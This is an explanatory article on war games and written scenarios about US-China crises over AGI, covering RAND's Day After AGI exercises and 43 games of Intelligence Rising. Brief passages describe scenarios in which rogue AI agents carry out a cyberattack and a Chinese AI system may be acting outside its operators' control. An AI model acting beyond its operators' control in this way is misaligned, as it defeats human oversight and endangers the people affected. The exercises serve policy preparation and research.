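# War games and scenario exercises of great-power crises near AGI

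## What these exercises are and how they are run

Since 2017 researchers and policy institutes have run war games and published written scenarios about an international crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Most set the United States against China. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a typical opening from Two Moonshots, an exercise they ran at RAND, a nonprofit American policy research organisation. US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme meant to reach AGI within 12 months. The players, acting as advisers to the president, must assess what the report means for American security, review the options their staffs have prepared and recommend a response, without knowing whether the Chinese timetable is realistic.

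In most of the scenarios, news of this kind amounts to a crisis because of the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting, perhaps decisive, advantage over its rivals. Scholars dispute this belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the objections that countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and that espionage could make any lead short-lived. An organiser can write the belief into the rules or let the players argue about it. Predd and colleagues left it open, and their players disagreed.

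No government has yet had to respond to a rival's AGI, so there are no past crises of this kind to study. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, a second RAND report with the same main title, expect crises and incidents to shape US policy on AGI, because the technology's effects are potentially so large and so hard to specify that the government can settle little in advance. They recommend gaming for problems where the important factors, and the links between them, are still unknown. The organisers watch what participants ask for and argue about, and use this to list what to find out or build before a real crisis, not to forecast one. The Hoover Institution, a research institute that is building an open archive of war games, likewise says that war games can help explain why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a conflict.

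The meaning of AGI is also uncertain. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require human-level performance or better on every intellectual task, while others depend on an AI's ability to climb rapidly to superhuman levels. Rendall and colleagues define it as doing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and they mention a few writers who maintain that AGI has already arrived. These differences affect play. A player who thinks of AGI as a very capable worker can respond to news that a laboratory has built one by calling for tests, while a player who expects it to become a superintelligence within weeks will feel that there is no time for them. Predd and colleagues found that participants' views on how long the government had to act depended on how they defined the term. Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, uses its own term, "radically transformative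 AI", for the most advanced AI in the game. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) regard this term as more general than AGI and perhaps more specifically defined.

### Five forms

Broadly defined, a war game is any game of conflict or crisis in which human decisions affect what happens next. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion or role-play in which participants decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. The work on AGI crises takes five forms, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

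| Form | Who makes the choices | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion-based tabletop exercise | One group, usually in the seats of one government | Notes on questions, disagreements and recommendations, which the organisers summarise in an after-action report |
| Rule-based game with opposing teams | Teams playing rival states or companies | A sequence of moves and countermoves, and an ending |
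| Controlled experiment | Many groups or individuals facing the same crisis, with one feature changed for some of them | Counts of choices, comparable across conditions |
| Simulation played by language models | AI models in the players' seats, often over many repetitions | Large sets of recorded choices, with whatever reasons the models gave |
| Written scenario | The authors | A narrative, sometimes with more than one ending |

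In practice, exercises do not always match the table. *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* (Alkire, Lingel and Hanser, 2018) describes how most tabletop war games run. Opposing teams plan operations in distinct moves, someone compares the plans and works out the result, the players hear it, and the cycle starts again. RAND's AGI exercises have a single American team. Nobody plays China, so it does only what the scenario specifies. The notes can record how people in the American roles reason about Beijing, but not how they respond to a live opponent who might surprise them.

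Game designers have long had to choose between free discussion and fixed rules. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) reported the charge that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them, and found that rigid-rule games often lacked substance. Controlled experiments can be replicated. Researchers give many groups the same briefing, change one feature, such as the weapons one side holds, and attribute differences in behaviour to that feature. But participants usually have a narrower set of options than a room of officials would think up for themselves. Language models make repetition easy, but a program then makes the choices, and a simulation without human decisions is only loosely a war game.

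Written scenarios come from a separate tradition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues trace it to Herman Kahn, who pioneered scenario analysis at RAND in the 1960s, and to Royal Dutch Shell, whose planners used it to handle the 1973 oil crisis much better than their competitors did. A RAND newsletter describes eight such scenarios for AGI, including one in which the world halts development after a large AI malfunction. An author can follow one chain of causes through years of story time, with no players to depart from the plot.

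### The parts of a game

A run is one group's playing of an exercise, and a turn is one round of decisions within it. RAND's AGI exercises have two turns and last two hours. Smith and colleagues report four runs of an exercise about a cyberattack that turns out to be the work of rogue AI agents. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that prepares decisions for the president. RAND designs the exercises for 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. Each participant represents the interests of an office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. RAND sets the story 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present.

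In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and takes questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences. The second turn opens with an update, in which the crisis has usually worsened. After responding to it, the players review their earlier advice, and in some runs they also "backcast", working out what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent or soften the crisis. A notetaker records the discussion throughout, including needs that the players imply but don't state.

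Games with opposing teams need more rules. In the first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, two teams played states and two played technology companies. Each turn, every team chose two policy actions and divided up its research effort without knowing what the others had chosen, and the facilitator then resolved everything at once. The limit of two actions made attention scarce, as it is for real leaders. Teams could also keep an action or their research plans secret, and the facilitator then resolved those privately. Secrecy matters a good deal in these games because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to act on guesses about how far the other has got.

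Adjudication means deciding what the players' moves lead to. In the simplest games the facilitator does this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two more formal methods. One is a matrix that scores an action by the resources a team has or commits to it. The other is a "white cell", one or more people whose only job in the game is to adjudicate, which organisers use when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Rulings can matter a great deal, as when a team tries to nationalise an AI company or switches on an advanced system whose safety nobody has established. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising did not all settle such questions in the same way. The hardest question to rule on is what an AGI can do. Organisers may fix this in the scenario, leave it to dice or decide on the spot.

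RAND's exercises need little adjudication because the designers write both turns in advance. They resemble what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, in which players respond to a prompt and explain their reasoning but their answers do not change the story. This helps research because every group gets the same second turn, so the organisers can compare their responses. It also means that a reckless recommendation in the first turn brings no retaliation in the second.

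### What the games are for

Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in gaming at RAND, distinguished four purposes of policy games in work from 2020 that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- System exploration: the organisers draw out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop.
- Alternative conditions: they compare how people decide when the circumstances of the decision differ.
- Innovation: they look for options that break with current policy.
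- Evaluation: they judge the players' choices against a standard of what the players ought to have done.

RAND's AGI exercises mainly explore a system, with some search for new options, since they produce lists of open questions, missing capabilities and unwritten plans. The controlled experiments compare conditions. For instance, an organiser could tell half the groups that China is a month from AGI and the other half that it is two years away, and see which groups consider sabotage. Evaluation is difficult for AGI because experts do not agree on the right response. The purpose also affects what kind of answer an organiser can expect. According to *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a War on the Rocks guide for officials who commission games, broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, while focused questions tend to produce more specific hypotheses.

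All four of Bartels's purposes involve collecting data. Many games are instead meant to teach, and Bartels calls the benefits of games for military education well documented. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of games. A teaching game succeeds if the players leave with a better feel for the problem, even if nobody recorded what they did, but a game meant to produce evidence needs careful records and similar conditions from run to run.

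Intelligence Rising is mostly a teaching game. Its designers wanted to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They describe it as primarily pedagogical, though also useful for exploration because players may attempt almost anything. Designers who want players to appreciate a danger will build a game in which it can occur, so its occurrence in play is weak evidence that it would occur in the real world.

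### From nuclear proliferation to AGI

The format of RAND's AGI exercises goes back to a study of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993), done for the US Air Force, put more than 200 officials, military officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists through four scenarios, set in the former Soviet Union, the greater Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Teams of six to 12 acted as advisers to the president. They began with "the day of" a critical change in the nuclear situation, then moved to "the day after", when someone had used a nuclear weapon. They finished with "the day before", months or years earlier, when policy might still have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. At each step, the team wrote a decision memo to the president.

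Millot and colleagues chose this design over several alternatives. They thought a literature review would cover only people who publish, interviews would take too long, and percentages from a questionnaire would suggest more precision than they could claim. They also rejected a two-sided game, with one group playing the United States and another a new nuclear power, because each game might develop differently, making the players' strategies hard to compare, and because running the games would distract the researchers from observing. The AGI exercises have kept the single team of presidential advisers, while "the day before" has become the optional backcasting at the end.

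Role-play about AI strategy started separately, in Britain. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, together with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, tried an unstructured exercise. Avin and others then reworked it, and in 2019 it became the first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising.

The number of runs grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. After RAND published its first after-action report, on Two Moonshots in October 2025, but before it published the second, Rich Girven of its AGI team counted 52 runs over the past year, across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) covers ten runs with 119 participants, about a virus that people had designed with AI. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page puts its total in the hundreds and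 describes the purpose as preparing policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, which suggests that many of the sessions were for training. The three after-action reports, on Two Moonshots, the rogue AI agents and the virus, cover 20 runs in total.

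## Intelligence Rising, 43 games of an AI race

In Intelligence Rising, unlike in RAND's AGI exercises, someone plays China. Other players run the companies that build the AI, so every team faces opponents who can surprise it. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped to design the game, facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. In a paper with Alexander Saeri, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what kept happening as the teams raced towards radically transformative AI (RTAI).

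In a typical game, the state teams are the United States and China and the company teams are Alphabet and Tencent, though Microsoft or Baidu sometimes plays. OpenAI and DeepSeek had also become options by the time Axios published *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news article about the game. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version in which each government team consisted of a president and a defence chief, and each company team of a chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory.

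Every team holds four stocks of points, and *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, lists their uses. Teams use hard power for military action, cyber power to hack others or defend themselves, and soft power to shape opinion, attract researchers and pass laws. The fourth stock, the budget, can buy more of the other three. Teams also spend "AI talent", which represents researchers, data and computing power, to move through a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. The version that the facilitators used for the 43 games has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services, a collection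 of more specialised systems with similar reach. Both count as RTAI.

A team wins by developing RTAI safely or by keeping one of its four stocks three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if anyone deploys an unsafe system or if global stability falls to zero. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, since one team's gain tends to be another's loss. This affects how much we can learn from its races about real ones.

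### One turn

Each turn of *Intelligence Rising* represents two years, according to the game's page at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and takes about 30 minutes to play. Players should expect four to six turns, according to the slides. With introductions and discussion, a session lasts about four hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the designers have tried hard to shorten it further, "and it just doesn't work".

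The facilitator begins each turn by describing the state of the world. Teams plan separately, then visit one another to bargain. Each team then commits to two free-form policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its talent to research or products.

Suppose that in an early turn, to combine a few of the published examples, China's government publicly invests in semiconductor factories and secretly sends hackers into Alphabet to copy its research. Alphabet opens a research centre in Africa to recruit talent and puts its existing researchers to work on a general language model. The American government offers more visas to AI researchers and uses its second action on the next election. The facilitator resolves the actions with six-sided dice, where a five or six is a success. If the hacking works, only China's team learns of it. If Alphabet's research works, Alphabet gains a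 point of talent and can go on to develop a text-completion product, worth a point of budget, or automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power. The facilitator then describes what happened over the turn's two years, adjusts global stability and starts the next turn. Every second turn, dice also decide an American presidential election, with odds that depend on events such as unrest or foreign interference.

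In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project, and each die had a one in three chance of success. If a single success was enough, a project with one unit had a 33 per cent chance, one with three units had about 70 per cent, and one with six had about 91 per cent. This is why players put so much effort into recruiting and poaching researchers, and why an attack on a laboratory's staff can end its attempt to build AGI.

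The limit of two actions also means a government that has committed both cannot respond if a rival, or a company from its own country, does something alarming in the same turn.

### One game from start to finish

That happened in a game that the facilitator and several players wrote up shortly afterwards. Gruetzemacher ran it online on a Saturday, most likely 27 February 2021, which would make it one of the 43. The United States team had two players, and each of the other teams had one. The person playing China had played before.

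China devoted many resources to secret actions from the first turn. Its early dice rolls went badly, but the effort kept producing results and gave it a strong lead in cyber power. The American team spent six in-game years negotiating the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel used for the talks. All four teams promised to stop nearly all research on new AI capabilities and focus on safety. A naval clash off Taiwan, in which each side sank a ship, almost derailed the talks, but China backed down because the agreement could not go forward without peace.

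The agreement was weak from the start. It had no arbiter, and AI companies that no player controlled had not signed it and continued their research. An earlier draft had committed China to refrain from hacking and to give up a point of cyber power, but China's player left this commitment out of the amended text. The American player, who had to sign at once to finish within the turn, did not notice.

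Then China came close to winning outright on cyber power. To prevent this, the American team agreed to let Alphabet research autonomous cyber weapons, in breach of the agreement. Alphabet's player also began work on AGI. He reasoned that some outside company might build it anyway, and that Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research. He would have preferred to work on it secretly but did not understand how secret actions worked, so everybody saw it. The American team had used both its actions and could not intervene.

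China used three points of hard power to attack Alphabet's headquarters in California, and seven points of cyber power to damage its servers and block an American military response. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, and its roll for AGI failed. The United States, in turmoil under a newly elected populist, tried to join a Chinese-led coalition, but the bill to do so failed its dice roll in Congress. The president retaliated with strategic nuclear weapons against Chinese technology companies and cyber forces. The strikes failed to stop the coalition because its cyber capabilities were too widely distributed, and it gained a decisive advantage. China chose to build comprehensive AI services and spent years checking their safety before full deployment. A final roll determined that they were safe. The game ended with Chinese-led communist rule over the world and the United States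 close to collapse.

The players' accounts show that much of this depended on small events during the game. China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet until Gruetzemacher told him in a private call that the world would condone military force. Gruetzemacher later thought that he should have rolled dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its research secret, and that Alphabet's open breach of the agreement was unrealistic. With a different ruling on either point, China might not have attacked California.

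One of the American players noticed that he was risking the world's survival to stop China from winning. He blamed himself and also the rules, which allowed one team to win or all to lose but gave no way for everybody to win. He had realised that a Chinese victory would be better than a disaster for everyone, but felt that acting on this would spoil a competitive game.

### What recurred

Many elements of this game were also common in the others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give few counts, because the three facilitators worked from memory and from notes on 17 of the games. The frequencies below follow the paper's wording.

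| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Teams stole model weights or research secrets | "one of the most common things seen in all games" |
| States raced through companies that they funded or backed | "most games" |
| States raced each other directly, often after nationalising companies | "a large minority of games" |
| The runner-up attacked to keep the front-runner from reaching RTAI | "quite a few games" |
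| Somebody used nuclear weapons | "a few games" |
| China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip plants | "around a third of the most recent games" |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly | "few games", with defections "common" |
| A team delayed deploying RTAI over imminent safety concerns | none |

Governments did most of the spying, but companies also did a good deal. In early turns, hacking gained a team some of a rival's research or set the rival back, and in later turns it could decide the game. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI while the other led in cyber power and could copy the leader's AI work. Laboratories and their governments sometimes pooled their cyber power for defence, but the outcome still depended on dice rolls. Players who had not secured their systems could lose the benefit of all their earlier work in the final turn.

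A successful theft did not necessarily put the thief ahead, and several teams often reached RTAI together on the last turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If two systems each had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, both would be safe only 64 per cent of the time. Theft therefore increased the danger even when nobody responded with force.

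The facilitators also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power. A team can build hacking capacity through secret actions, whereas troops and weapons accumulate in public. Many players seemed to feel that hacking broke fewer norms than military force. The Singapore game fits this pattern, since China's cyber lead became alarming only when it was nearly large enough to win.

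### Blocs, and the companies inside them

The rules treat companies and governments as separate teams, but players soon formed blocs along national lines. People playing China and its company often spent most of their turns at one table and planned their actions together without being told to. American governments had to work harder for cooperation, usually by offering something in return, such as favourable regulation. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources.

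Nationalisation tended to come late in the games, and it tended to work better for China. American governments more often settled for a public-private partnership, which could leave the company with the final decision on whether to deploy RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think China's closer control helped it coordinate. However, the facilitators had built some of this difference into their rulings. An American team that tried to nationalise a company might have to pass an extra roll for opposition in Congress, or win a soft-power contest that represented the company's legal challenge. The games therefore cannot confirm that China would find nationalisation easier.

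American elections also caused trouble. The US team often spent its actions helping its party win, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that races in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that he saw the same thing happening in reality. But the players decided what a new president would do, and the facilitators found that even Americans were not good at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties.

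### Attacks on the leader

The attacks usually came from a bloc, such as China and Tencent, after espionage or a public announcement had shown that the other side was close to RTAI. Many were cyber operations to halt or steal the research, while others used military force. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the runner-up attacked because it saw the deployment of RTAI as a threat to its existence. Players expected RTAI to give its owner a decisive advantage, and no treaty protected the states that came second.

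Fear of an accident could add to this. China was more likely to respond with a physical attack when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety. But a rival may also fear a system because it reliably does what its developers intend. The facilitators frequently saw strong safety efforts end in failure because a state that was behind started a conflict to avoid living permanently under its adversary's values.

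Fighting never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of AI researchers and safety research, and gave every team a reason to deploy quickly before it lost the chance. However, the rules probably made late attacks more attractive than they would be in reality. On the final turn, a team about to lose has little reason to hold back, because play stops before it faces the retaliation that a real government would have to live with.

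Before the endgame, military force mattered mainly around Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies need. China sometimes blockaded the island, and in around a third of the most recent games it invaded and seized the plants of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chip manufacturer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not define "most recent". Losing Taiwanese chips set American companies back significantly, and China could gain if it got the plants running again. But the facilitators did not find that Taiwan usually determined the outcome. Disruption slowed AI development without stopping it and made the two sides more suspicious of each other. The facilitators suspect that their games understated the damage, because they had assumed that new plants in Arizona would open earlier than seemed likely at the time, and those plants would have much less capacity than Taiwan's.

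### Why nobody waited

In almost all games, the facilitator offered the team with RTAI the option of delaying deployment, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it. Ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation, because in at least 25 of the 43 games most participants were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. The players who ran companies also spent much of the game telling both governments how important safety was. As RTAI came closer, though, they put most of their talent into capabilities and either left the missing safety research until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it.

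A team that expects a rival to deploy next turn gains little by waiting, because it gives up the win and the world still depends on the rival's system being safe. Alphabet's player reasoned this way in the Singapore game. China decided in the same game to spend years on safety checks, but by then it had a decisive advantage and no competitor to worry about. Its decision may not contradict the statement that nobody delayed, because the facilitators had in mind a team that holds back a finished system, and China may have planned the checks from the outset. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that competition, more than indifference to safety, kept the other teams from waiting.

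Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that outcomes were frequently better when players paused development before reaching AGI or comprehensive AI services to allow time for safety checks. They add that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

Rivals did negotiate in the endgame, particularly in games where players portrayed the leaders more realistically, but these talks usually failed. The two governments had minutes to agree who would deploy, what the other would receive and how each could check on the other, and both expected the result to be permanent. Neither could be sure how safe the other's system was, because laboratories often keep safety research private when it might reveal what their AI can do. There was also no time to share such research and adapt it to a different system.

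Hurried agreements often collapsed into cyber or military conflict before the game ended. The defection rule helps explain why. After a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification, as with a treaty made in the last half hour. Usually at least one party with substantial research capacity chose to cheat.

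### Early agreements and the autonomy guarantee

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to favour agreements that begin years before anyone is close to RTAI. In their experience, the best chances of a good outcome came when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over several turns and then signed treaties that allowed thorough verification of states and companies. Development would slow until the parties could verify, with very high confidence, that RTAI was safe. Even then, the facilitator typically rolled dice to decide the ending, because nobody knows whether safety researchers will solve the technical problem in time.

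Verification addresses the fear that a rival is cheating, but not the fear of what happens to the loser if the rival reaches RTAI first without cheating. The paper proposes a guarantee of autonomy to address this second fear. Whoever deploys RTAI first would leave other states, democratic or not, free to keep their own governments and values. Leaders may accept enormous risks to avoid coming second if it would end their state's independence. If they expect to go on governing their country, they have much more to lose from attacking the front-runner than from letting it finish.

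Over the years, the facilitators, who describe themselves as committed to Western values, grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially under an agreement that secures the autonomy of Western states. They consider that far better than a global catastrophe. American leaders would have to offer China the same assurance, and both sides would have to accept that a form of government they oppose might last indefinitely.

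They see several difficulties with such a guarantee:

- The winner might break its promise once it has RTAI and nobody can compel it to keep its word. To prevent this, the parties might build technical safeguards into the AI systems themselves and let each other inspect the work. That would mean cooperating on their most sensitive national security technology to a degree that states have never attempted.
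- Some states want territory that others hold or govern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Russia's attempts at annexation, China's position on Taiwan and the conflict between the two Koreas. A promise to respect every state's autonomy would require governments to give up such aims.
- Autonomy itself is hard to define. If China won and refused to let Western states build their own RTAI, they might have to depend on Chinese systems that follow Chinese principles on censorship and surveillance. China would have the corresponding problem with American systems.

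The evidence for the guarantee is indirect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no game in which players agreed on a guarantee and the runner-up then held back because of it. They infer its value from games in which no such promise existed and the runner-up attacked. The proposal fits best when a single system comes to dominate. When several teams reach RTAI on the same turn, each would have to make the promise and keep it, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such agreements understudied.

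Better policy ideas might also change how the races go. In the 43 games, government players tended to react to existing problems and struggled to invent effective rules. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies pursued RTAI or large-scale job automation. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which brings research on advanced AI governance into the game. They left games with the policy tree out of the paper, so its findings do not show whether players with better policy options reach agreements earlier or keep them longer.

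The facilitators had the impression, from conversations during and just after play, that people left the game more ready to believe in rapid, drastic change from AI and more modest about strategic plans. CSER describes surveys of participants before and after the game as part of its evaluation, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues were preparing a separate study with surveys and interviews to test what players take away.

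## RAND's games in which China appears to pull ahead

Each of RAND's Day After AGI exercises covers a single crisis and stops before the outcome is known, whereas a game of Intelligence Rising covers about a decade of story time and ends with a winner or a catastrophe. RAND's players act as presidential advisers, who hear two scripted instalments of the crisis and recommend a response to each. Two of the scenarios begin with evidence that China is overtaking the United States. Two Moonshots opens with a Chinese plan to build AGI, and Cyber Surprise with a working AI that has started to repair the weaknesses in China's computer networks. RAND ran each of these scenarios six times, with 10 to 16 players per run.

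### What the format records

The players discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared, so a player who recommends sabotaging a Chinese project may have picked the idea from a list. The recommendation is more revealing if the player thought of it unprompted.

Smith and colleagues explain that analysts who watched a session review the notes and pick out the judgements on which they think the group's decisions depended. They use these to list open questions, missing capabilities and plans ("playbooks") that have not been written. The resulting reports cover arguments well but are weak on numbers. Smith and colleagues, for example, write of "many" participants or count the sessions in which a subject came up, but do not tally who took which side. Once RAND has enough runs of one scenario, it plans to look for trends and hopes to judge which policies are best.

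The value of the players' advice as evidence also depends on who they are. For RAND's game about rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues first looked for officials whose offices deal with AI policy. They then widened the search to agencies with national security duties that AGI might affect, and to people recommended by invitees or RAND experts. They wanted to include policymakers without technical expertise, since such people would help make decisions in a real crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. One group was made up of officials only, while another had one official among 12 people. A cabinet might not decide what such a group recommends.

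Running a scenario six times does not make it an experiment, because RAND keeps improving its exercises between runs. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and to the staffs' options each time to sharpen the discussion. RAND did the same in 1995, when it applied the Day After method to attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a scenario, set around the turn of the century, in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and comes into conflict with the United States and its allies. Researchers ran it six times in five months, revising it as they went and using each run to refine their basic concepts.

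RAND funds the work from its own income and from gifts. The donors that Smith and colleagues list include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund much other research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND's policy is that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations.

### Two Moonshots

In the first turn, players receive the intelligence report on China's US$200 billion, 12-month programme. In the second, a leading American AI company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct support.

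Both turns rest on claims that participants cannot check. A budget and a deadline show what Chinese leaders intend, but not whether Chinese researchers can deliver. The American company reports an achievement, which is stronger than a plan, but it wants the government's help and so has a reason to exaggerate. A performance threshold also means little until outsiders know what the test measures. Predd and colleagues report that participants recognised they had to judge both claims, and wanted the government to build the capacity to understand what AI developers are doing at home and abroad. Girven lists credible technical verification first among the needs that came up across the six runs. The others were a framework for dealing with the leading AI companies, rapid analysis of threats, and the ability to act at short notice.

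The company's claim also changes who seems to be ahead. In the first turn, the Americans have reason to fear that China will reach AGI first. In the second, an American company may already have it, which would give Beijing the same reason to interfere that Washington had a turn earlier. There was no Chinese team, so Beijing's fear would come up only if an American player thought of it.

Many of the recommendations concerned the American companies. Participants debated what was holding the companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw an opportunity to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or classified data. These measures do not require hostile action against China, but they could cause harm at home. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 other games, about economic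 disruption from AI. Players in those games warned that AGI could displace workers much faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. Adopting AI faster to keep pace with China might therefore make the United States less stable, while slowing down might mean losing economic and geopolitical ground, and the players found no easy way to resolve this dilemma.

The sharper disagreement in Two Moonshots was about China. Some participants worried more about falling behind than about AI's threats to humanity, and they recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Others emphasised the safety risks and were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente with Beijing, an understanding short of an alliance, because they thought it would serve humanity's longer-term security.

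### The beliefs behind the split

This disagreement also depended on what participants thought AGI would do for the country that had it, so learning more about the Chinese programme could not settle it alone. They debated how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first. If the first country would gain a lasting advantage, a president might accept great risks to avoid coming second. But if rivals could catch up within months, or if a country needed years to put AGI to use, coming second would be a setback like others that governments often live with. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly which was true.

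According to Predd and colleagues, participants' views on this point affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but undermine "strategic and crisis stability". Crisis stability means that neither side expects to gain by striking first when tensions are high. An attempt to disrupt the Chinese programme could weaken that stability, since Chinese leaders would then have to wonder what the next attack would be and whether to act before it came.

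An example with invented numbers shows how a player might weigh the two fears against each other. Suppose a player thinks that, if the United States shows restraint, there is a 50 per cent chance that China reaches AGI first and a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that harms everyone. If the United States races, the chance of China coming first falls to 30 per cent, but the chance of disaster rises to 15 per cent. Racing therefore cuts the risk of a Chinese victory by 20 points and raises the risk of disaster by 10, so it is the better choice only if a Chinese victory would be more than half as bad as the disaster. A player who believes in a lasting first-mover advantage will rate a Chinese victory as very bad, unlike one who expects the United States to catch up. A player who thinks racing adds 30 points of disaster would refuse to race even if the two outcomes were equally bad.

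The calculation leaves out the entente, which might lower both risks if it held. A player can consistently believe both that AGI is dangerous and that whoever has it first will dominate. That player has the most to gain from an agreement with Beijing, but also the most to lose if Beijing cheats. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw late agreements collapse when players were in this position.

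Time mattered too, and participants' estimates of how much they had varied with their definition of AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they let agencies question the facts and point out consequences. A group that skips them because it believes AGI is imminent loses a chance to check that belief. This is a particular problem in Two Moonshots, where the urgency comes from a Chinese timetable and a company's account of its own product.

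Predd and colleagues infer the connection between beliefs and recommendations from what people said in discussion. Participants may have based their policy recommendations on their view of AGI, or they may have arrived with a view of China and then found a theory of AGI that supported it. It is hard to tell which from notes of a two-hour meeting. An organiser could test the connection by asking participants for their beliefs in advance, or by telling some groups that any advantage from AGI would last and others that it would soon disappear.

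### Cyber Surprise

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, summarises RAND's report on the game Cyber Surprise. The crisis begins when American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering work such as analysing code, writing it and repairing its vulnerabilities. As the system comes online, the United States starts to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks.

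Intelligence agencies often get into a network through flaws that its owner has not noticed or has not repaired. If an AI finds and repairs these flaws faster than outsiders can discover new ones, the agencies can no longer watch what happens inside or carry out sabotage that depends on getting in. Repairing one's own computers is clearly defensive, but an AI that can find weaknesses in Chinese software can presumably find them in American software too, so the players had reason to see LING MAO as a possible weapon.

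Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Taiwan suffers crippling cyber disruption just before a major typhoon, which threatens its chip production and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, an AI may be acting outside its operators' control, or a third party may be exploiting the confusion. Perhaps because the scenario may involve an AI out of control, RAND also included Cyber Surprise in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which compiles observations from 26 games.

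Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, either sabotaging the rival system or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it", a phrase from nuclear strategy for a state that has a reason to launch its missiles early because it expects to lose them to a first strike.

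If, for example, the United States could still enter 100 important Chinese systems and LING MAO closed off ten each day, a week-long investigation would leave 30. The US government would know more about who carried out the attacks but would have lost most of its ability to respond through cyberspace. A player who also expected China's advantage to last would see little chance of regaining that access. The players did fear a lasting shift in the balance of power, and according to the newsletter, this fear could justify taking risks despite possible retaliation.

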